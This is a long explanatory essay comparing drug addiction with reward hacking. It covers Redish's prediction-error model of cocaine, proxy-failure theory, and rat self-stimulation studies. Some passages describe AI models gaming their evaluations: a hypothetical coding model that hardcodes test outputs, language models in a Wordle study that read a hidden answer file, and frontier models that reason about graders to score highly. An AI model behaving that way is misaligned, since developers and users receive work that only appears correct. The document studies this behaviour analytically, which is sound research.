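# How drug addiction differs from reward hacking in machine learning

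## What addiction and reward hacking are, and how they have been compared

Drug addiction is a disorder in which a person keeps taking a drug despite serious harm to their health, work or family. Reward hacking is a failure in machine learning in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Writers on artificial intelligence often liken reward hacking to addiction because in both, a learner gets the signal of success without succeeding.

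Suppose a man uses cocaine every day. He skips meals, ignores his sister's calls and spends the rent money. The drug triggers brain activity that would ordinarily follow something good for him, but without the good thing. Now suppose a language model is being trained to write software. A developer gives it a program that miscalculates delivery dates, along with ten automatic tests, and the training process scores the model by how many tests pass. The model adds ten lines, one per test, that return the expected date whenever that test's input appears. All the tests pass, but customers whose orders aren't covered by them still get the wrong date.

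### What clinicians mean by addiction

The American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM), a US professional society, adopted its current definition of addiction in September 2019. ASAM's *Glossary of Addiction* (2021) defines addiction as "a treatable, chronic medical disease" involving interactions among brain circuits, genes, environment and life experiences. In people with the disease, substance use or other behaviour becomes compulsive and often continues despite harm. ASAM (2019) states that prevention and treatment are generally about as successful as those for other chronic diseases.

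This definition describes a pattern of behaviour over time, so a single binge does not meet it. It also does not specify a mechanism, so a theory of how cocaine affects learning explains at most part of the disease, and that part may shrink as the disease progresses. According to *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026), researchers long regarded addiction solely as the result of drugs directly stimulating the brain's reward systems, but many now also see it as an established habit and a disorder of behavioural regulation. On that account, dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward and learning, matters relatively less as addiction progresses, while the system built on another messenger, glutamate, matters more. Most comparisons with machine learning start from dopamine, so they probably fit the early stages of addiction best.

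Long-term cocaine use also makes it harder for people to estimate how much they would benefit from other available actions. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles* describes a neuroimaging study that found cocaine addiction dampens an error signal that guides learning. The man in the example may therefore misjudge the value of dinner with his sister as well as the value of the cocaine.

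### Reward, value and error

That error signal has a precise counterpart in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and having them scored. The learner observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number measuring success at the task. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The value it assigns to a situation is its estimate of the reward that will follow.

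Reward prediction error is the gap between the reward a learner predicted and the reward it receives or newly expects. Neuroscientists commonly hold that dopamine carries this error in the brain, where better-than-expected outcomes strengthen the behaviour that led to them. Suppose a rat has learned to expect two drops of juice from a lever and gets five. The error is plus three, and the rat's estimate for the lever rises. If the lever keeps giving five, the rat comes to expect five, the error falls to zero and the estimate stops changing. An ordinary reward therefore stops driving learning once the learner fully expects it. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed that cocaine is an exception because it adds a part to the error that no learning can cancel, which *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) describes as a noncompensable increase.

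In a language model, the policy is the trained network. During training, a grader (a test suite, a human rater, or another model) scores the network's attempts, and the network's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring actions more likely. The parameters normally stay fixed during deployment, the later phase in which people use the model. People have no separate phase in which learning stops, so a cocaine user keeps learning from every dose.

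Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, describe reward hacking as agents appearing successful under the evaluation signal while violating the intended objective. The intended objective is set by someone other than the learner. If no developer had wanted correct delivery dates, the ten added lines would be a good way to pass ten tests. Addiction doesn't require such an outside party, because the drug mainly harms the person who takes it.

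Two related terms are narrower than reward hacking. Reward tampering means altering the process that computes or delivers the reward. Wireheading is an older term for an agent directly stimulating or controlling its own reward signal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the term to the rats that Olds and Milner fitted with brain electrodes in 1954, and treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. The model with the ten added lines did not tamper with its reward, since the tests ran exactly as the developer wrote them. At first glance, cocaine looks more like tampering than like those ten lines, so it matters which kind of hacking one compares with addiction.

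### "Addictive" as a loose description

Researchers have applied the word "addiction" to machines in different senses. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) mentions earlier work that derived the conditions under which simple learning agents in the video game Snake develop "addictive" policies toward a drug-like reward. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, report that reinforcement learning can make a policy "addicted" to a visible payoff, such as a balance or a score on a dashboard. The training changes the policy so that it pursues the displayed number even in domains outside its training, at the expense of the real task.

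Roth and colleagues call hacking addictive in a weaker sense. They had three language models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, with access to a mock file system in which one hidden file held the answer. Each model completed twenty runs of ten games and remembered the earlier games in each run. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first found and used the file. Once a model had used the file, it was almost certain to do so again. They report this in a section titled "Hacking Is Addictive".

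That experiment did not change the models' parameters. A model that has found the answer file has the file's location in its memory for the next game, and reading it again is the easiest way to win. Also, if some runs were prone to hacking from the start, the hack rate after a first hack would exceed the overall rate even if the first hack had no influence on the second. In a separate experiment with five models, Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban reduced hacking without eliminating it. A ban in a prompt is not a consequence, so this result only slightly resembles drug use despite consequences. They measured persistence within one session, and the clinical definition of addiction requires much more than persistence.

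### One theory for both: proxy failure

The most developed case for treating addiction and reward hacking as one phenomenon comes from outside AI research, from a team working in neuroscience, economics, ecology and the study of science. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) set out to unify the many versions of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call the common phenomenon proxy failure, which occurs when a measure diverges from the goal it stands for once someone or something uses it to reward or select. The measure need not become useless for this to count as proxy failure.

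Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats, then for tails alone because the corpses had become a nuisance. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Rats without tails began to appear in the streets, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

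John and colleagues describe every such case with four roles. The regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback to others. The goal is the state the regulator seeks to bring about. The agents are whatever the feedback acts on, and they need not be human, conscious or even active. The proxy is the output or property of the agents that the regulator uses as a stand-in for the goal. Regulators can rarely do without a proxy because they cannot observe most goals directly, cannot foresee every consequence of an action, and have to rank options on a single scale to choose between them consistently.

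On this theory, pressure toward failure arises when two conditions hold. First, feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, so that incentives or selection push the proxy up. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain several causal routes, including some that raise the proxy without serving the goal. Killing rats serves the goal and yields tails, but farming them yields only tails and is often easier, so feedback on tails shifts effort toward farming. Nobody has to intend this, because random variation and selection will eventually find the easier route.

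John and colleagues concede that their proposed link between complexity and failure has not yet been rigorously tested. They also stress that pressure toward failure need not end in failure. For instance, the risk of bankruptcy limits how far a firm's internal targets can drift from what customers want. In addiction, they count self-control and legal and social constraints among the forces that counter the pressure, and they note that most people restrain their impulses to use drugs from day to day.

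### How the roles map onto the brain

For addiction, the theory works whether the goal is the organism's fitness, utility or wellbeing. The proxy is the dopamine signal, which John and colleagues treat as one of the brain's proxies for value in a broad sense. They associate it more with wanting something than with enjoying it. Bursts of dopamine accompany unexpected rewards and change the strength of connections between neurons. Over time, those strengths also become proxies for the average value of the actions and stimuli they represent.

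The regulator is the system that ranks behaviours, a circuit linking the basal ganglia, the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. The "agents" are the neural representations of actions and stimuli, which compete for limited attention, time and energy. A drug raises dopamine directly, which strengthens the connections active during drug use and makes drug-seeking more likely. Repeated use also lowers overall sensitivity to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses. Everything unrelated to the drug, including meals, loses value by comparison, which is why the user misses them.

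John and colleagues themselves point out that a pattern of synapses cannot game anything. In their account, the strengthening process works as usual, but the signal driving it no longer tracks what it used to.

They leave a full treatment of AI to others, but the scheme extends easily to the coding model. We can apply it to the model as a whole or to the strategies within it.

| Role | Hanoi | Addiction, as John and colleagues describe it | Coding model as a whole | Strategies within the model |
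|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Colonial government | Brain circuit that ranks behaviours | Developers, acting through training | Training process |
| Goal | Fewer rats | The person's fitness or wellbeing | A program that works | A program that works |
| Proxy | Tails delivered | Dopamine signals, synaptic strengths | Tests passed | Tests passed |
| Agents | Residents | Neural representations | The model | Strategies stored in the parameters |

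The table leaves out a difference between cocaine and the other two cases. The people of Hanoi delivered real tails and the coding model really passed the tests, so both produced what the regulator counted. Cocaine changes the count directly, by raising the dopamine signal without any of the events that normally raise it, much like a Hanoi clerk recording tails that nobody had brought in. John and colleagues' scheme covers both kinds of failure as routes to the proxy that bypass the goal. Anyone trying to prevent the failure would want to distinguish them, because choosing something better to count does not stop the count from being falsified.

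### Why the choice of level matters

What addiction most resembles in machine learning depends on what we treat as the agent. If the agent is the whole person, addiction looks like cheating one's own brain, because he finds the money for cocaine and buys it, knowing what it does, and gets a signal his brain evolved to reserve for other things. The closest machine is then one that gets hold of its own reward. We could instead treat synaptic patterns as the agents. When dopamine rises, the connections active at the time grow stronger, so the closest machine is an ordinary network in training, whose parameters shift toward whatever scored well.

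Two essays from AI safety forums use almost the same image to describe how reward shapes a trained agent and how drug use changes an addict, and in this respect the two processes are closely alike. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that we should not assume the trained agent values reward as such. A system rewarded for picking up trash learns routines for recognising trash and putting it away, but it need not learn to want the reward. *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents* describes the shift from occasional to chronic drug use as a set of structural changes that "carve out grooves" in the addict.

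Evidence also supports the whole-agent view, at least for recent systems. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, systems used to find reward hacks by accident while trying out behaviours at random, whereas recent language models often reason about how their work will be evaluated and then deliberately act to get a high score, which no synapse does.

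The two levels require different evidence. Comparing a model before and after training can show whether training strengthened a hack. To show that a model hacks for the sake of the score, researchers need evidence that it represents the grader and acts on what it expects the grader to do. Craving is a state of a whole person and should not be equated with a parameter update, so the fact that a network received reward does not show that it wants more.

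John and colleagues published their article together with twenty commentaries, several of which address this question. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on the broader view from which one observes the system. From the standpoint of the dopamine system, addiction is a success. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, assign the roles differently, treating each of a person's many goals as a separate proxy for evolutionary fitness. The goals approximate fitness well when they balance one another, and addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single one. This suggests a different defence, which is to keep pursuing many goals. They extend it to AI by recommending a variety of systems with different objectives.

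In their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) deny that there is a correct level. They write that proxy failure is always relative to a particular assignment of regulator, goal and agent. They also reject the suggestion that the larger system should always set the standard. When a company profits by getting its customers addicted, for example, the customers' goals should arguably come before those of the market that contains them.

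This position is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison. If the roles can be assigned freely, almost any pair of failures will fit the scheme, so the fact that addiction and reward hacking both fit is weak evidence that they work alike. It is more informative to check whether the same assignment suits both. Synapses correspond fairly well to parameters, but a person corresponds less well to a model, because the goal in addiction is the person's own wellbeing, while the goal in reward hacking is what the developer wants.

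### Ainslie's objection

In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) asks why addiction counts as a failure at all. Natural selection is too slow to correct anyone's choices within a lifetime, he argues, so human goals must in practice be based on reward. Fitness cannot be the standard, because people happily choose things that reduce it, such as birth control. But if reward is the standard, addiction is hard to single out, because it uses the same neural machinery as adaptive choice and earns its reward in the same way. Ainslie argues that addiction differs only in the time course of its reward.

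He proposes to call an addictive proxy a hijacker when the preference it produces is temporary. A goal is an objective that survives temporary preferences. One mechanism that could produce such preferences is hyperbolic discounting, in which the present value *V* of a reward of size *A* at a delay of *D* days is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. Let *k* be 1. Cocaine on Friday is worth 10, and it would spoil a visit from the man's daughter five days later, worth 30. Ten days before that Friday the drug has a present value of 10/11, about 0.9, and the visit 30/16, about 1.9, so he plans to stay clean. On Friday itself the drug stands at 10 and the visit at 30/6, which is 5. He takes the drug, and later wishes he had not. Under exponential discounting, where each day of delay removes the same fraction of value, the ratio between the two would never change and neither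 would his mind. Ainslie also allows for a second mechanism, a brief burst of rewarding power from a drug or from emotional arousal, which people partly fail to anticipate when they plan.

Ainslie says that if the preference for the drug were stable, it would differ from a normal goal only in eventually reducing evolutionary fitness. He associates that view with the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued in 1988 that an addict's behaviour reflects the addict's preferences. John and colleagues had already objected that this argument rules out neural proxy failure by assumption. Ainslie's criterion allows addiction to count as proxy failure without appealing to a goal the person does not hold.

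Braganza and colleagues respond warmly to Ainslie's commentary, but mostly to other parts of it. They accept that proxies in the brain must work over much shorter times than evolution does. They also discuss his remark that a proxy may become a goal, using money as their example, and connect it to the human capacity to form and examine goals that evolution never set. They do not address the time-course test there. Their general answer is that failure depends on how one assigns the roles of proxy and goal. This does not settle the matter, because Ainslie was offering a reason to prefer one assignment, in which the goal belongs to the person and lasts beyond Friday night.

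The cocaine user's preferences at one hour conflict with his preferences at another, but the coding model in the example has no preference for honest repairs that returns once the tests have passed. If it writes the ten lines at every opportunity, its disposition is stable, and by Ainslie's standard there is no hijacker. The conflict is between the model and the developer. This seems to be the deepest difference between the two cases at the level of whole agents, and it makes "the model is addicted to reward" misleading even where reward strengthens behavior by a similar mechanism.

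### Points of comparison

The four roles do not settle how a failure takes hold or how anyone might end it. Cases that fit the scheme equally well can still differ on these points:

- Where the signal is made. Dopamine comes from the user's own neurons, while a test score comes from a grader outside the network.
- Who can reach it. A drug gives its user direct access to the signal. A model may be able only to satisfy the grader, or it may have the means to rewrite it.
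- What the signal changes, and when. Synapses change throughout life, whereas a model's parameters normally stop changing at deployment.
- Whether learning can cancel it. An ordinary reward loses its teaching effect once the learner predicts it, and a drug or a faulty grader may or may not behave in the same way.
- How far its effects spread. A habit may stay with one drug or one kind of test, or it may alter conduct in settings that have nothing to do with either.
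- What it does to competence. The same process that entrenches the failure can wear down the learner's other abilities, leave them as they were or improve them.
- How it is undone. People stop, relapse and undergo treatment. Developers can correct the grader, retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy of its parameters.

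## Cocaine in a model of learning by prediction error

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, Redish (2004) proposed that cocaine adds to the prediction error an amount that no learning can cancel. He added a term for the drug to one equation in a standard learning algorithm and simulated a learner that came to choose the drug too often. Because he wrote the idea as an equation, readers can see exactly where in a learner the drug would have to act. Experimenters could also test the idea on rats, and for cocaine the results mostly went against it.

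### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a method for estimating how much reward lies ahead. The learner moves through a series of situations, called states, and stores a value *V* for each one. Each time it leaves one state and enters another, it computes an error:

δ = γ^*d* × [*R* + *V*(next)] − *V*(current)

*R* is the reward the learner receives on entering the new state. *V*(next) is the value it has stored for that state, and *V*(current) is the value it has stored for the state it is leaving. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Its exponent *d* is the time the learner spent in the old state, so the longer the wait, the less whatever follows counts. The first part of the equation is what the move was worth, and δ is how far that was above or below the estimate, *V*(current).

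The learner then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error, where η is the learning rate:

*V*(current) ← *V*(current) + ηδ

The term *V*(next) lets value spread backwards from the reward. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a lever then appears, and pressing the lever brings juice. At first only the juice produces a positive prediction error, which raises the value of the lever state. The appearance of the lever then produces a positive error too, which raises the value of the light. After enough repetitions, the error occurs when the light comes on and no longer when the juice arrives.

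Dopamine neurons behave much like the prediction error, δ. Wolfram Schultz's team found that they fire in a burst when a reward is surprising but not when a cue has already predicted it. According to Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Read Montague and colleagues recognised in 1996 that this pattern matched δ. Schultz (2011) writes in *Potential Vulnerabilities of Neuronal Reward, Risk, and Decision Mechanisms to Addictive Drugs* that 75 to 90 per cent of dopamine neurons respond to reward prediction errors. They fire less when a reward is worse than predicted.

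### What Redish changed

If dopamine carries the error, a drug that raises dopamine chemically should produce a positive error of its own. Redish called this surge *D* and rewrote the equation for the moment when the animal receives the drug:

δ = max{γ^*d* × [*R* + *V*(next)] − *V*(current) + *D*, *D*}

The operator "max" picks the larger of the two quantities in the braces, which are the ordinary error plus the drug's surge, *D*, and the surge alone. The sum is larger when the ordinary error is positive, but when it is negative, the surge alone is larger and the negative error, or disappointment, is dropped. The resulting error can therefore never fall below *D*.

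Redish writes that the equation turns back into the ordinary one when *D* is zero, but as written it would still discard negative errors because of the maximum. The floor makes sense only if it applies where there is a drug.

A small example shows the effect of the floor. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), the next state is worth 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The natural reward and the drug both give *R* = 1, and the drug adds a surge of *D* = 0.025. Redish used the same *R* and *D* in one of his simulations. The learned values of the natural reward and the drug both start at zero.

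| Times received | Value of the natural reward | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 |
| 136 | 1.000 | 1.252 |
| 1,036 | 1.000 | 3.502 |

The drug and the natural reward have similar values for the first few dozen receipts. The natural reward's value then settles at 1, the reward's actual worth, and its prediction error goes to zero. The drug's value passes 1 at the thirty-sixth receipt. After that, every receipt produces an error of 0.025, a tenth of which is added to the value, so the value keeps rising by 0.0025 per receipt without limit.

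In the last row, the learner predicts 3.5 and receives 1. An ordinary learner would compute an error of −2.5 and lower its estimate sharply, but this one computes an error of +0.025 and raises its estimate.

The surge alone would not have this effect. If we delete the maximum and keep *D*, the drug's value settles at 1.025, as it would for a natural reward 2.5 per cent larger. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, also observe that without the maximum, the drug's value in Redish's model becomes stable after a few learning steps. So the model depends on the claim that the brain cannot register that a drug was worse than expected, a much stronger claim than that drugs raise dopamine.

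Redish used *R* to explain why people take the drug early on, when it is simply very rewarding, and the slow accumulation of *D* to explain the later move to compulsive use. The model produces a transition to addiction without assuming that the brain becomes more or less sensitive to dopamine.

### The predictions

Redish's simulated learner chose between the drug and a competing reward. It chose the drug less often when the competing reward was larger, even though the value it assigned to the drug kept growing with use. The more experience it had with the drug, the larger the competing reward had to be to have the same effect. Redish suggested that this may explain why treatments that offer patients vouchers for not using cocaine work, but only partly.

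The same growth in value makes the learner less sensitive to cost. A cost of 0.5 is half of a value of 1 but only a seventh of a value of 3.5. In the simulations, the number of choices, scaled to 1 at zero cost, fell as cost rose, with a slope of −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug. At those slopes, a cost of 0.2 reduces choices of a natural reward by about 30 per cent and choices of the drug by about 16 per cent.

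Redish offered this as a test against Becker and Murphy's theory of "rational addiction", which, as he read it, implied that drugs and natural rewards would be similarly sensitive to price. By 2021 he said that both models produce growing insensitivity to price, so it no longer distinguishes them. He also distinguished his model from Ainslie's explanation, which is based on hyperbolic discounting. The simulated learner discounts the future hyperbolically, as people do, but it keeps choosing the drug because of the dopamine surge.

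The model also predicts that a drug will cause two dopamine bursts, one at the cue and one at the drug itself, however experienced the user. With a natural reward, the burst moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it. Redish could already cite support from rats that had learned to associate a sight and sound with cocaine. Both the cue and the drug sharply raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine signals. Later work by Aragona and colleagues also found both surges, but the cue's was in the core of the accumbens and the drug's was in its shell. Redish takes this as confirmation with a complication. The complication matters because the equation has only one δ, and signals in two places may not have the same effect on learning.

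Redish's model predicts that blocking, a standard effect in animal learning, should not occur with drugs. Suppose a rat learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same food. The rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, which leaves no prediction error to learn from. Psychologists say that the tone has blocked the light. In the model, a drug always produces an error, even when the tone predicts it perfectly, so the light should gain value as well.

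### The tests

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this with rats that gave themselves cocaine. One group heard a tone with the drug from the start, while a comparison group took cocaine with no signal. Both groups then took cocaine accompanied by the tone and a light together, and the experimenters measured whether the light alone had become rewarding. It had in the comparison group, but not in the rats that had already learned to associate the tone with cocaine, so cocaine showed ordinary blocking.

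Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested the floor more directly. They trained rats to press two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then took one lever away and reduced the dose on the other. Under Redish's equation, the remaining lever should still have gained value. With both drug terms in the worked example halved, to *R* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.0125, a lever already worth 1 still gains 0.00125 per dose. If a smaller dose of cocaine than expected can disappoint rats, the lever should have lost value. The results did not fit the model, as Redish acknowledges.

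He replies that most rats that take cocaine are not addicted. In self-administration experiments, the majority stop when the drug becomes hard to get, and only a small proportion will do almost anything for it. He describes this proportion as similar to that of people who become addicted. The model might describe that minority, and averaging over all the rats would hide the match.

As evidence he cites *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014), which reports a blocking experiment on 134 rats with either food or nicotine as the reward. In ten daily sessions, the experimenters paired a first cue with the reward or, for the comparison groups, presented the cue without the reward. In four more sessions, they paired a second cue with the reward. The rats could then press a lever to switch on the second cue, and the experimenters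 recorded the share of all presses that went to that lever, with 0.5 meaning no preference. The food rats showed blocking, with a share of 0.69 in the comparison group and 0.59 in the group that had already learned to predict the reward from the first cue. Among the nicotine rats, the shares were 0.55 and 0.57, with no reliable difference.

That is weak evidence for the predicted absence of blocking. The test for a difference in blocking between food and nicotine gave *p* = 0.08, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. More seriously, neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue reliably more than chance. If the comparison rats never learned about the cue, there was no learning for the first cue to block.

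The more suggestive result is that the seven nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue pressed for the second cue at 0.74, against 0.50 for the least responsive quarter. Food rats chosen in the same way showed no such gap. Redish interprets this as what his model predicts for the few vulnerable animals. Seven rats picked out after the fact are enough to justify another experiment but not to settle the question. Redish also notes that nobody knows whether the rats that will cross an electric shock to reach cocaine are the ones in which blocking fails. Until someone identifies the vulnerable animals by an independent measure and then tests them for blocking, any failed prediction will be too easy to dismiss as a result from the wrong rats.

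Jaffe and colleagues also suggest that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Nicotine makes dopamine neurons fire more bursts, whereas cocaine slows the removal of dopamine already released and inhibits the neurons' firing. If bursts signal the prediction error, Redish's equation fits nicotine better than cocaine, the drug he designed it for.

### Multiplying the error instead of adding to it

Schultz's account of cocaine relies on the same distinction between brief bursts of dopamine and its background level. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine, which makes each burst bigger. It also raises the background level, which partly fills in the dips that would signal a worse-than-expected reward. But when a reward is exactly as expected, there is no burst to enlarge, and Schultz argues that a raised background is a poor imitation of a burst.

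On this view cocaine multiplies errors, whereas in Redish's model it adds a fixed amount, *D*. Suppose a reward is worth 0 or 2 with equal chance, averaging 1. If the drug multiplies positive errors by 1.5 and negative errors by 0.5, the learned value *V* settles at 1.5, where 1.5 × (2 − *V*) equals 0.5 × *V*. The learner overestimates the drug's value by half, but the estimate is finite. If the dose never varies, the estimate is correct and blocking should occur, as Panlilio and colleagues found.

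Schultz thinks the value would keep rising past the reward's true worth until saturation stopped it. He also thinks stimulant drugs may cause random bursts without any reward. These bursts would let an animal learn about cues that blocking normally excludes, which is the same prediction that failed for cocaine. He presents all this as speculation about possible vulnerabilities rather than as an explanation of addiction.

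### Tolerance and a ceiling on value

Redish called it "highly unlikely" that the value of a drug grows without limit, since the brain has mechanisms that compensate for drugs, and he proposed a correction in the original paper. He multiplied every *R* and *D* by a factor that shrinks by 1 per cent each time the drug is received, so after *n* receipts it is 0.99^*n*. In the worked example, the steps of 0.0025 would then shrink too, and together they could add no more than 0.25. Redish reported that simulations with this factor behaved much as before but kept every value finite. Dezfouli and colleagues accept that the factor solves the problem but object that its use to a decision-maker is unclear.

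The model limits the drug's learned value with a mechanism that a learner might need anyway. The learner keeps a running average of its reward per action and counts a new reward only to the extent that it exceeds this average. In a healthy learner this standard, the basal reward level, is a sensible measure of what time is worth. Each dose of the drug pushes the level a little above the true average, towards a fixed maximum, and each natural reward lets it drift back.

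The model subtracts the basal level after taking the maximum, so the smallest possible error is now *D* minus the basal level. With *D* at 0.025, the error can be negative even for cocaine once the basal level exceeds 0.025. The model represents tolerance as this rise in the basal level, which steadily reduces the drug's effect on the error. In the simulations, the drug's value rose for a long time, levelled off and then fell somewhat.

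The biological evidence for a rising standard comes from Ahmed and Koob, who measured how strong a stimulus had to be to activate rats' reward system. This threshold did not change in rats with limited access to cocaine, but rose progressively in rats with extended access.

Dezfouli and colleagues regarded the most important fault in Redish's model as its leaving the learner's handling of ordinary rewards intact. Their model corrects this, because the raised basal level applies to food as much as to cocaine. After 1,000 simulated drug exposures, a natural reward produced a smaller error than in a learner that had never had the drug, and after 2,000 the error was smaller still. Because a high basal level penalizes waiting more, the learner also increasingly took a small immediate reward over a large delayed one. It also showed blocking for cocaine, as the rats did.

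The model also reproduced drug seeking that persists despite punishment. In an experiment by Vanderschuren and Everitt, a signal that rats associated with shock stopped them from seeking cocaine after limited use but not after prolonged use, while it always stopped them from seeking sugar. The simulated learner behaved the same way when a lever gave a shock followed by the drug.

The model has a problem when the shock comes after the drug, because the coming shock then enters the equation through *V*(next). If *V*(next) is −10 in Redish's version, the ordinary error is hugely negative, but the maximum still returns the floor of 0.025. This maximum is what makes the drug impossible to compensate for. Dezfouli and colleagues kept it in their own model, but they point out that it makes the learner press the lever from early on, however severe the punishment that follows. They call this prediction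 questionable and suggest either replacing the maximum with a softer kind of averaging or assuming that the brain learns about harm through another mechanism.

### Wanting, liking and planning

In the worked example, the drug still gives a reward of *R* = 1 the thousandth time, and only its learned value has grown. Someone in that position would pursue the drug harder and harder for the same reward.

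Experiments on rats give some support for separating the two. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson measured rats' facial expressions of pleasure and disgust while altering their brain chemistry. Changing dopamine altered how strongly a reward reinforced behaviour but didn't affect the expressions of pleasure, while changing opioid signals did. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull a reward exerts, separately from "liking", the pleasure it gives. Redish identifies wanting with value, so that a rat wants to go wherever a much more valuable state is within reach. The learner needs the prediction error to acquire wants, but the error itself is neither wanting nor liking.

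Tunstall and Kearns (2014) found a similar split in *Cocaine Can Generate a Stronger Conditioned Reinforcer than Food*. Their rats pressed levers for cocaine and for grain pellets, each with its own cue. Cocaine was the weaker reward, yet its cue could become the stronger motivator. Any model in which a cue's value settles at the size of the reward has difficulty explaining this result.

But wanting in this sense explains only part of what addicts do. The learner in the equation stores a number for each state and acts on it. Redish gives the example of an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which takes planning rather than well-practised habit. A teenager who starts smoking to look attractive has a false belief about the consequences, a different mistake that can be explained without a dopamine surge.

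In 2008 Redish and colleagues reviewed theories of addiction and concluded that all could be restated as ways in which a decision-making system with several parts can fail. One is the failure described by the 2004 equation, in which excess dopamine inflates the value of a drug. Others include habits that form too fast, steep discounting of the future and wrong expectations. On this view, addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, and the right treatment depends on which are at work in a given patient. Treating the 2004 equation as an account of only one failure among several is a large retreat, and probably a justified one given the blocking results, but it makes the general theory harder to refute.

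### How the dopamine account stands

Schultz, whose recordings started this line of work, concedes that there is considerable debate over whether dopamine causes learning at all. Recording neurons cannot settle the question, but experiments in which researchers stimulate dopamine neurons and see animals learn suggest that dopamine contributes to several forms of learning.

The effect of long cocaine use on the signal resembles Redish's surge less than one might expect. Takahashi and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in rats that had earlier given themselves cocaine. The neurons failed to go quiet when an expected reward did not arrive. This resembles the missing negative error in Redish's model, except that it persisted after the cocaine use. But the neurons also responded more weakly, and with poor timing, to unexpected rewards. Takahashi and colleagues infer that the neurons were receiving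 worse information about expected rewards.

Brain imaging in people with cocaine addiction also shows a weaker error signal. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain’s Reward System* traces the weakness to the reward received, whereas the previous finding traces it to the reward expected. Both findings are compatible with a surge at the moment of drug-taking, which is all that Redish's equation describes. But they suggest that a chronic user's error signal is damaged the rest of the time.

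*Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) goes much further and argues that models of this family misrepresent addiction. Manu says they assume that dopamine is both necessary and sufficient to drive addictive behaviour, and objects that mice lacking dopamine still come to prefer cocaine. She also cites work showing that rats wait longer between doses when each dose is larger, which suggests that they keep a steady level of the drug in their bodies. A learner that only seeks value has no reason to wait. She adds that many people recover without treatment, and that people with severe dependence still weigh the size, delay and effort of rewards when they choose.

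Some of this criticism does not apply to Redish, who wrote in 2004 that raised dopamine was probably not the only reason drugs are addictive. His simulated learner also weighs alternatives, so evidence that addicts do so does not count against his model. The mice are harder for the model to explain, because without dopamine there is no *D*. The rats that wait are also hard to explain, because nothing in the equation represents having had enough. Manu wants models that include a person's motives, distress and social circumstances. That seems right for predicting who relapses, but such models would not replace an account of what cocaine does to learning in the seconds after a dose.

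### Where the drug enters

A learner can also overvalue something because its reward is wrong. Suppose a faulty dispenser gives a rat twice the intended juice, so that *R* is 2 instead of 1. The rat's value for the lever rises to 2 and stops there. This value is higher than the experimenter intended, but it correctly predicts the juice the rat gets. A test suite that passes broken code is the same kind of fault, although language models usually learn by comparing whole attempts rather than by this equation.

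In Redish's model, the reward *R* is accurate. Once the drug's value has reached 3.5, comparing what the learner got with what it expected correctly gives −2.5, but the drug overrides that result before it can change the value. Because the drug acts on the teaching signal after the evaluation, a better measure of reward would not help this learner.

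## Rodents that stimulate their own reward circuits, and rodents that turn drugs down

Drugs and electric currents can both act directly on an animal's reward signal. In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, let rats send current into their own brains by pressing a lever. Most rodents with access to a drug or to stimulation do not become compulsive, and many prefer something else when given the choice. Some rats did come close to the famous image the experiment left behind, of an animal that keeps pressing until it dies. *Reinforcement or Reward in Learning*, an encyclopedia entry, describes rats willing to press "to the point of starvation or exhaustion".

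### Olds and Milner's rats

The discovery was an accident. Olds meant to stimulate a part of the midbrain involved in sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed. According to Olds's account, quoted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), this rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild current. Olds could steer it almost anywhere by giving it a little current for each step in the right direction. X-rays indicated that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, though according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* nobody definitively verified the location.

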